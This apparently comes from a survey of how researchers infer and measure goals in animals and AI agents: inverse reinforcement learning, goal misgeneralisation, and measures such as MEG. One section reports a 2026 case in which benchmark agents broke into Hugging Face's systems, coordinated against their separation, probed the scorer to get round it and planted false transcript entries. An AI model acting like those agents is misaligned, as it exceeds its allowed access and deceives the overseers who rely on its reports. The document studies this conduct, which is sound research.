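If supposing that a chess program wants to win saves a million bits over a year of games, a translator of a few thousand bits is unimportant. But the goals "20 degrees" and "19 to 21 degrees" take almost the same number of bits to state, and the sand machine's two goals predict exactly the same jars, so the choice of language can decide which goal comes out simpler. Penalising complexity is therefore more useful for telling whether a system has a goal than for telling which of several similar goals it has.

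### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A behavioural measure depends on how the observer defines the agent, its surroundings and its possible goals.
2. Examining the system's internal states does not avoid the problem, because goals need not be encoded there in any recognisable form.
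3. Different attributions of goals can be equally valid, provided that each predicts well in its own context.
4. So a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, and does not reveal an objective property of the system.

The argument for the first premise uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. Even when there is cheese, the mouse might want that particular piece, any piece, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry. With a second mouse, each one's best move depends on what the other does, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

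A realist can accept nearly all of this, because difficulty in finding out what the mouse wants does not show that there is no fact about it. A mouse that expects cheese in one corner will go there even if the cheese is missing, so the missing cheese causes trouble only if the observer ignores what the mouse believes. Experiments can distinguish between some of the finer alternatives. Even if there is no fact about whether the mouse's goal includes mozzarella, it could still be a fact that the mouse wants food rather than warmth.

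In support of the second premise, Rajcic and Søgaard point out that two systems can pursue cheese through entirely different mechanisms, and that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse can be searching for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. Neither point is a serious problem for a realist like Tugby. A wine glass and a dry biscuit break for different reasons, but both are fragile. Facts about a thing can also depend on its surroundings. Whether a man is an uncle, for example, depends on his siblings. Only a realist who thinks goals are wholly internal has to reject the mouse example.

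Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the classifiers may have been unsuitable, but they think the deeper reason is that the weights do not directly encode goals. The result is weak evidence for this, because a network's weights determine how it responds to every input. If a network can do only one of the tasks, anyone who has its weights can find out which by running it on examples of both.

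Rajcic and Søgaard's more interesting evidence comes from biology. They cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that cells in mouse brains track the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If they are right, inner representations are a less promising basis for objective goals than Okasha hoped.

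A realist has to reject the third premise, which is essentially Dennett's view. Rajcic and Søgaard adopt it because the behavioural measures they criticise rely on his account of goals. Their argument therefore works best against researchers who accept that account and also claim to have measured a property that exists independently of any model. It gives someone who starts from Tugby's view little reason to change their mind. Dennett might object to the conclusion, since he thought that patterns exist whether or not anyone describes them. Two observers who disagree about what a goal is will still agree that 1,600 bits is less than 5,000 if they use the same temperature record and code.

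Rajcic and Søgaard see some use in the existing measures, but want researchers to be open about the assumptions behind them. They recommend watching how AI agents behave in realistic simulations, without first trying to define or detect the agents' goals. Observers would still need some candidate goals in mind to decide which situations to simulate.

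## Inferring an AI agent's goal from what it does

So far the candidate goals have mostly been states a system could end up in. Researchers who study AI agents usually represent a goal by a *reward function* instead, which assigns a number to each state or action. The agent's goal is to collect the largest total over time. A reward function can represent trade-offs that an end state cannot, such as how much longer a delivery robot should take to avoid a small risk of breaking a vase. But the observer has to infer all of these numbers instead of a single state.

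In *reinforcement learning*, a designer chooses a reward function and a computer searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem, which is to find the reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is the best possible. They suggested that *inverse reinforcement learning* could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help a scientist find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

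### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose a robot moves along a row of three rooms, A, B and C. Each minute it either stays where it is or goes to a neighbouring room. Wherever it starts, it goes to C and stays there.

The obvious explanation is a reward of 1 for every minute that the robot begins in C, and 0 for the other rooms. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight. Each minute of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), which is 0.5 here. A robot that stays in C collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Starting from B, it gets nothing in the first minute and then half of 2, so its total is 1. From A, its total is 0.5. No other policy does better from any room, so the robot's policy is *optimal* for this reward.

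It is also optimal for a reward of 5 in every room. The total is then 10 whatever the robot does, so every policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives Ng and Russell's general condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every state s and every action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

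Here P is the probability of moving to state s′, V(s′) is the total the policy would collect from there, and each sum is over all possible next states. In words, the policy's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. If the reward is the same everywhere, all states are equally valuable, so no action leads to better states than any other.

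A varying reward causes the same problem if the agent cannot affect it. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

Less extreme rewards also fit the robot's behaviour. A minute in B could be worth 0.3 or 0.9 points, and the robot should still go on to C. It would do better to stop in B only if B were worth more than C.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, explains that researchers add a second requirement to get a unique answer. One family of methods picks the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the constant reward, whose margin is zero. But researchers choose this requirement themselves, and nothing in the robot's behaviour shows that its real reward has the widest margin.

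### Reward shaping

Suppose a reward can also depend on which room the robot moves to. An observer can then take any reward that fits and construct endlessly many others. Choose a function Φ (phi) that gives a number to each state. Whenever the agent goes from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. In the example, let Φ be 4 for room B and 0 for the other two.

| Move | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
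|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B to A | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| B to C | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| C to B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay in C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the two moves into B earn the most, but leaving B or staying there earns a negative reward. If the robot goes from C to B, comes straight back and then stays in C, its total is 3 + 0.5 × (−4) + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets by never leaving C. The detour would also have earned 1.5 under the original reward. Someone who saw only the last column might miss this and guess that the robot wants to get into B.

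The additions cancel in the same way on any route. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Every Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends only on where the robot starts. If it starts at B, for example, every policy's total falls by 4, so the best policy is still the best.

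Engineers call this *reward shaping* and use it to guide an agent during training without changing which policy is best. If training worked perfectly, two robots, each trained on a different one of the two rewards in the table, could behave identically.

### Agents that are bad at getting what they want

Ng and Russell assume that the agent acts optimally, but people and most AI systems don't. An AI agent that gets a hard question wrong may have been trying to answer correctly, or it may have answered wrong on purpose.

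*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the agent's reward function and the *planner* p is whatever turns that reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So without some assumption about the planner, behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

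Their most striking example is a perfectly anti-rational agent. Suppose the robot's reward is −1 for each minute in C and 0 elsewhere, and its planner always chooses the policy with the *lowest* total. The robot goes to C and stays there, for the lowest possible total, −2. It behaves exactly like a rational robot that earns 1 for each minute in C. In general, if (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), where the planner −p reverses the sign of any reward before passing it to p.

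The anti-rational explanation is almost as simple as the rational one if complexity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and its reward. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so complexity gives little reason to reject the anti-rational explanation.

Simplicity can even favour the wrong explanations. Anyone who has a pair that fits can run the planner on the reward and obtain the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to that minimum:

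- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces π.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The second pair with both signs reversed.

The reward in the second pair is much like the one Shah constructed for the twitching robot.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that every sensible account of a human being is longer than the useless ones. A sensible account must describe each bias in detail, including *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, which a full account would also have to include. They support their conjecture with evidence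 that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person. They also concede that their simplicity results depend on the choice of programming language.

In practice, nobody would take the anti-rational robot seriously, because it would need all the skill of a rational robot to find the worst policy so reliably, and it is hard to see why anyone would build it or how evolution would produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann would not disagree, but they point out that this reasoning relies on an assumption about what agents are like, which the observer did not get from the behaviour. They call such assumptions *normative* and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want.

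Looking inside the robot might not help either, because choosing the largest R and choosing the smallest −R are the same calculation. But someone who wants to help the robot get what it wants would carry it to C under one description and keep it out under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that if a helper knows nothing about the reward, then whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest possible.

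### Watching the agent in other environments

The observer could learn more by changing the rooms. Suppose the robot's reward is 0 in A, 1 in C and some unknown amount b in B. The observer offers the robot a choice between being locked in B for good and a coin toss that locks it in C or A. Being locked in B is worth 2b. Being locked in C is worth 2 and being locked in A is worth 0, so the coin toss is worth 1. If the robot chooses the toss, b is at most 0.5. The observer can work out b by varying the odds to find where the robot switches.

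The observer still can't tell whether C is worth 1 point or 100, because the agent's choices stay the same if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or if the same amount is added to every room. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. It is harmless, since the agent's order of preference doesn't change. Amin and Singh speak of *experimental* unidentifiability when two different rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. This second kind disappears if the observer sees optimal policies in a class of environments that covers every possible way for actions to lead from one state to another.

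The result holds only if the agent acts optimally in all these environments and has the same reward in each. Its reward must not depend on where an action leads. Otherwise shaping would still be possible, because the cancellation works however the rooms are connected. (If Φ is the same in every room, shaping only adds a constant.) The observer also has to rule out the constant reward, which fits anything the agent does, or else see every action that the agent considers equally good. Seeing only one of them could mislead the observer, because a robot that is indifferent between the rooms could still go to C every time.

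Observing the agent in more environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the anti-rational robot will do what the rational one does in every new building. Observers therefore have to assume something about how well the agent plans. A common choice is that it is *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. This assumption allows for occasional mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because an observer who relies on it will interpret the mistake as a preference.

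The condition that the agent acts optimally everywhere is also hard for real AI agents to meet. An agent learns its policy in a limited range of environments and may do badly in others. Bad performance in a new environment could mean that the agent lacks the ability to do well there or that its goal differs from the one its designers intended.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of the second possibility. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin, which also ends the level.

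During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of each level, next to a wall. A computer generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. It learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

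This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In new conditions, the agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one its designers intended. Knowing exactly which reward they had used did not tell the designers what the agent had learned to pursue. In training, running right to the end and running to the coin had always earned the same reward. The training rewards therefore could not favour one goal over the other, just as an observer could not have told from the agent's behaviour in training which one it was pursuing. The agent probably learned to go right because that was easier to learn.

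Moving the coin counts against one candidate goal but leaves others, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that it was moving right and not looking for a wall. But it always started on the left, so it may have been moving away from its starting point. Someone could check this by starting it in the middle of a level or at the right-hand end.

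The agent also had a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to states in which the agent was at the wall but had not yet gone through. Across 950 images from the game, its estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. An observer who studied only the critic would therefore say that the goal was to reach the wall, whereas the movements alone would suggest that it was to go right.

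Other games gave similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so its choices depended more on colour than on shape.

A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and had to collect keys to open them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. It was treating keys as worth having for their own sake, which nobody could have seen while keys were scarce.

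### Later tests with CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and again found that the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023) shows that a success rate can be misleading. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right then got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where it was somewhere else. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the first figure is not good evidence on its own that the standard agent was after the coin. As Langosco and colleagues had noted, an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way to the end of the level. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

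More varied training can change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues put the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to get it anywhere in the level. How much variation is needed depends on the task. In the maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

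*CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent trains with the coin at the right and then keeps learning in the new levels without reward information. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, this agent went back for the coin.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can retrieve a secret string, the "flag", by exploiting a known weakness in a piece of software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

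METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included each agent's *chain of thought*, the text it generates while working out what to do. No one has this kind of evidence for a thermostat or a rat, though a system's account of its reasons may be incomplete or wrong.

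The investigators used AI agents to label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. One agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tests, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
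| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts do not show which reason was the main one. At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two reasons, so an observer who saw them searching through files could not tell which one was behind the search. The investigators therefore had an AI agent judge each agent's primary motive. It classified about 60 per cent as mainly wanting to understand or access the scorer, and about 30 per cent as mainly wanting solutions or records. METR considers these two motives hard to tell apart, because many agents may have wanted the records for some purpose other than finding a solution.

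The agents' situation supports METR's conclusion better than the percentages do. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal one. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible to solve as intended. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. Learning how the scorer worked would help them get round this check.

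The agents were mistaken. OpenAI was not running such a check, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. An observer who did not know about this false belief would have seen agents that could have had a perfect score at any time but kept working for days, and would naturally have concluded that they were not after a score. As with the cat at the mousehole, identifying the goal correctly depends on getting the agents' beliefs right.

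Some behaviour is hard to explain by a desire for a score alone. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Some of them wrote that this was altruistic, but some also believed they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a flag. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. METR found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something interesting.

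METR cautiously concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, calls this the most common reason. METR had no time to check the labels for the 100 agents in detail. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, which itself accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which could make that agent's reasons look better than they were. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false entries agents had created while testing ways to fool the scorer. The ones METR found were all small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

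The investigation covered only a limited period and seven agreed questions, which did not include how the agents' motives arose in training or what they would have done in other circumstances. The circumstances probably mattered, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. How agents behave on those targets may be a poor guide to how they behave when they can succeed honestly.

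A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators seemed unable to do ablation experiments, which remove a possible cause to see what changes. In such an experiment, investigators could truthfully tell new agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents then submitted the flag and stopped, that would support METR's explanation, but if they kept looking for a way into other systems, they would seem to have some further aim. However, OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, and METR could not ask it any questions.

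## Measures of goal-directedness for AI agents

METR's investigators judged the agents' motives by reading and labelling transcripts. Other researchers have tried to calculate from an agent's behaviour how strongly it pursues a goal. Some of their measures score a goal that the observer supplies, as Andrew's did. For example, an observer might measure how strongly a delivery robot is trying to reach the kitchen. Even if the kitchen scores high, another goal might score higher. Other measures search many possible goals for the one that best fits the behaviour. This can find a goal nobody had thought of, but only among the kinds of goal the observer allowed for.

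### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which can do either. It turns Dennett's test of predictive usefulness into a number. For a goal that the observer supplies, the calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function.
2. Work out how agents would behave if they pursued that utility with varying reliability. For each average utility an agent could achieve, take the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.)
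3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the agent really does. The agent's MEG is how much better this policy predicts its actions than random choice would.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 give each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's average utility and β (beta) represents the agent's reliability. If β is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best action more often. For a longer series of decisions, u also depends on what the agent is likely to do later.

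The formula is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the agent's actual policy and π_β is the predicted one. The sum is over the agent's decisions, a is the action it takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions available to it. E is the average over the runs that π produces.

MacDermott and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The table compares four of the policies from step 2.

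| Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Average log probability of the mouse's moves | Improvement on random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 80% | −0.50 | **0.19** |
| 99% | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best prediction is that the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which gives it a MEG of 0.19. An observer who assumed that the mouse almost never makes mistakes would predict its moves worse than someone tossing a coin. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

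The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides. After ten trials, the first mouse's moves are typically about seven times as probable if the mouse is pursuing cheese with 80 per cent reliability as if it is moving at random. The factor is 1,024 for the perfect mouse. Scores add up over decisions, so an agent that makes a hundred choices can score far higher than one that makes a single choice. Scores from environments of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

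MEG avoids some of the difficulties with inferring rewards. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out. A utility function scores zero if it gives every outcome the same value or if the agent cannot affect its value. A lectern also scores zero, because it can do only one thing.

However, a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative, which describes an agent that reliably does badly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could instead give such agents a negative score. That would assume that agents try to get what they want, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

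Random choice is also a weak baseline for testing whether a goal helps predict behaviour. Suppose a robot could go left or right, but its motor always drives it left when someone switches it on. It would get the maximum score for the goal of being on the left, but the goal adds nothing to the prediction, as with Yudkowsky's coin that always lands heads.

### Searching for a utility function

If the observer doesn't know an agent's goal, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the agent's MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest. The observer still has to decide which features of the world the utility can depend on. If it depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or not care. The first two have the same MEG, for the reason just given.

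A bad choice of features can hide a goal completely. If the observer considers only utilities that depend on whether the mouse ends up on the left or the right, even the perfect mouse scores zero, because it goes each way half the time. At the other extreme, if the utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, including Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

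They also prove that if an agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. For example, if a rat's choices affect what it eats only through which box it reaches, it is at least as goal-directed towards the boxes as towards the food. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the later outcome. But, as with a simple success rate, the observer can't use the highest score to tell which outcome is the end and which is only a means.

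MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, and wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal region in steps, and measured MEG for an optimal agent at each size.

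| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal region grows, although it rises slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the region is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. Optimisation power also gives wide goals lower scores, for a similar reason.

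The search's score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal region. A utility function that rewards only that part predicts the agent's route better than the true reward does, so the search finds a narrower goal than the one the agent's policy was optimal for. If someone walled off the nearest squares, an agent that could plan a new route would go to the rest of the goal region, which the narrower utility function does not reward.

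The search can also miss the best utility function. When the goal was a single square, the best candidate it found scored 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8. The candidates were small neural networks adjusted step by step, and this procedure can stop at a utility function that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the search's result as a lower bound.

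In another experiment, the agent moved at random some of the time and otherwise took the best action for the true reward. With 10 per cent random moves, its MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With 50 per cent, the figures were 0.2 and 2.9. The gap is surprisingly large for an agent that was otherwise acting optimally. This is probably because, in MEG's model of unreliable agents, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than those that lose little, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, an observer who is wrong about how an agent makes mistakes may find a utility function that predicts its behaviour ten times better than its real reward does.

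Calculating MEG requires trying out different policies in the agent's environment, so a recording of the agent isn't enough, and the calculation may take too long in complicated environments. MEG also covers only the situations the agent actually gets into, so two almost identical agents can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places. On CoinRun's training levels, the two candidate goals would have scored about the same.

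### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks as if it serves some goal or other, without trying to identify the goal. They generate policies in three ways:

- They pick one at random from all possible policies.
- They give every state or move a random reward, usually between −1 and 1, and find a policy that is the best, or nearly the best, for that reward.
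- They do the same with a *sparse* reward, which is close to zero except in a few randomly chosen places. To earn it, an agent may have to plan many steps ahead.

A policy's goal-directedness, G, is how probable it is under one of these methods divided by how probable it is under a less goal-directed one. For instance,

G(π) = P(π | best for a random reward) / P(π | picked at random).

For example, the robot from the previous section moves between rooms A, B and C, which are in a row. It has two options in A, three in B and two in C, so there are 12 possible policies. Suppose each room has a random reward and the discount factor is 0.5, as before.

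| Policy | Chance that it is best for a random reward | G |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay there | 1/3 | 4 |
| Go to C and stay there | 1/4 | 3 |
| From A, stay; from B or C, end up in C | 1/12 | 1 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a robot that never moves scores zero, which is a welcome result. For any single room, there is a reward that explains why the robot stays. It scores zero because no reward makes it best to stay in all three rooms, unless they are all worth exactly the same.

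The top row is harder to interpret. Going to B scores higher than going to C only because B is in the middle, so the robot never has to pass through a bad room to reach it. A high score also means that many different rewards would explain the policy. Here, a third of all rewards make going to B the best policy. An observer can therefore be more confident that the robot has a goal while knowing almost nothing about the reward except that B is worth the most.

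Xu and Rivera's method, like Rudner's, uses equal weights in several places. Picking policies with equal probability only multiplies every score by the number of policies, which is 12 here, so it doesn't affect their order. The weights on rewards do matter. If the observer records the two halves of room C as separate rooms, each with its own random reward, the best place is somewhere in C half the time instead of a third of the time, although the building is the same. Rudner's count had the same problem when the secretary split one budget into two.

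Using sparse rewards is also a choice of weights, one that favours rewards that are nearly zero in most places, so it does not avoid the problem. Xu and Rivera compare their method with measures by Orseau and colleagues and by Kosoy, which can give more weight to utility functions with short descriptions. The observer's list of rooms would then no longer determine the result, but the result would depend on the language used to write the descriptions.

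Most environments allow far too many policies to calculate G directly. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies by two of the methods and train a *classifier*, a program that sorts examples into groups, to tell which method produced each policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, then G is p/(1 − p).

Xu and Rivera first tested their classifiers in 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. They computed the best policy for half of the environments and used random policies in the rest. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was how often a policy stayed in the same state. The policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and passed through states from which they could reach more states.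 In environments where actions had randomly chosen effects, the best policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little evidence for telling them from random ones. The classifiers also could not reliably distinguish sparse rewards from ordinary random ones in these small environments.

Xu and Rivera's results in a taxi-driving game were mixed. They changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the policy look less goal-directed, but the classifiers' ratings hardly changed. Xu and Rivera describe this as evidence against their classifiers and call these experiments inconclusive.

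They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, with the training signal coming either from every word-like unit of a text or from only one or ten of them. A classifier could distinguish these versions by their internal activity, even on a different set of texts. This shows that the kind of training affects a model's internal activity. The result is much weaker evidence about goals, because a model can learn from a sparse signal without pursuing a goal.

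### How fully a language model uses its abilities

An agent may do badly at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

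A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each reading is off by about 10 per cent. To find out how well the model could do, Everitt and colleagues ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size for every block and picks the two that seem tallest. Suppose, with invented figures, that random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's 16.8 and the model's 16.35. The model's score is its gain over random towers divided by the simulated builder's gain, which is 1.35/1.8, or 0.75.

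The other tasks follow the same pattern. In one, the model divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also has to build the towers, while one in five of its actions goes wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building without taking them.

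The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. The score also differed from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when they also had to decide what to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

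The estimate of ability is the weakest part of the method. A model can stop measuring early in the one-block task too, and Everitt and colleagues treat the number of readings it takes there as another sign of goal-directedness. If a model makes little effort in both tasks, the method will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. A model may also be good at every part of a task but bad at putting the parts together. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though in three of the tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

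Even a perfect version of this test would measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once might be putting little effort into the tower or a lot of effort into finishing quickly, and it would get the same score either way. An experimenter could test this by letting the model request twenty measurements with a single command. If the shortfall disappeared, the model was probably trying to save steps.

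A high score is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model wanted above all for its developers to release it, and believed they would if it built good towers. It would use its full abilities and score 1. The score would correctly measure the model's effort, but nobody could tell from it why the model was trying.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes a newer test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades "purpose" in levels. At the lowest level, a system only reacts to what happens. At the second, it can restate a goal but is easily diverted from it, and at the third, it keeps the goal within a single session. The test examines how well a system keeps its goal despite ambiguity and deliberate attempts to redirect it, so it is close to a measure of persistence.

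### Reading goals from internal states

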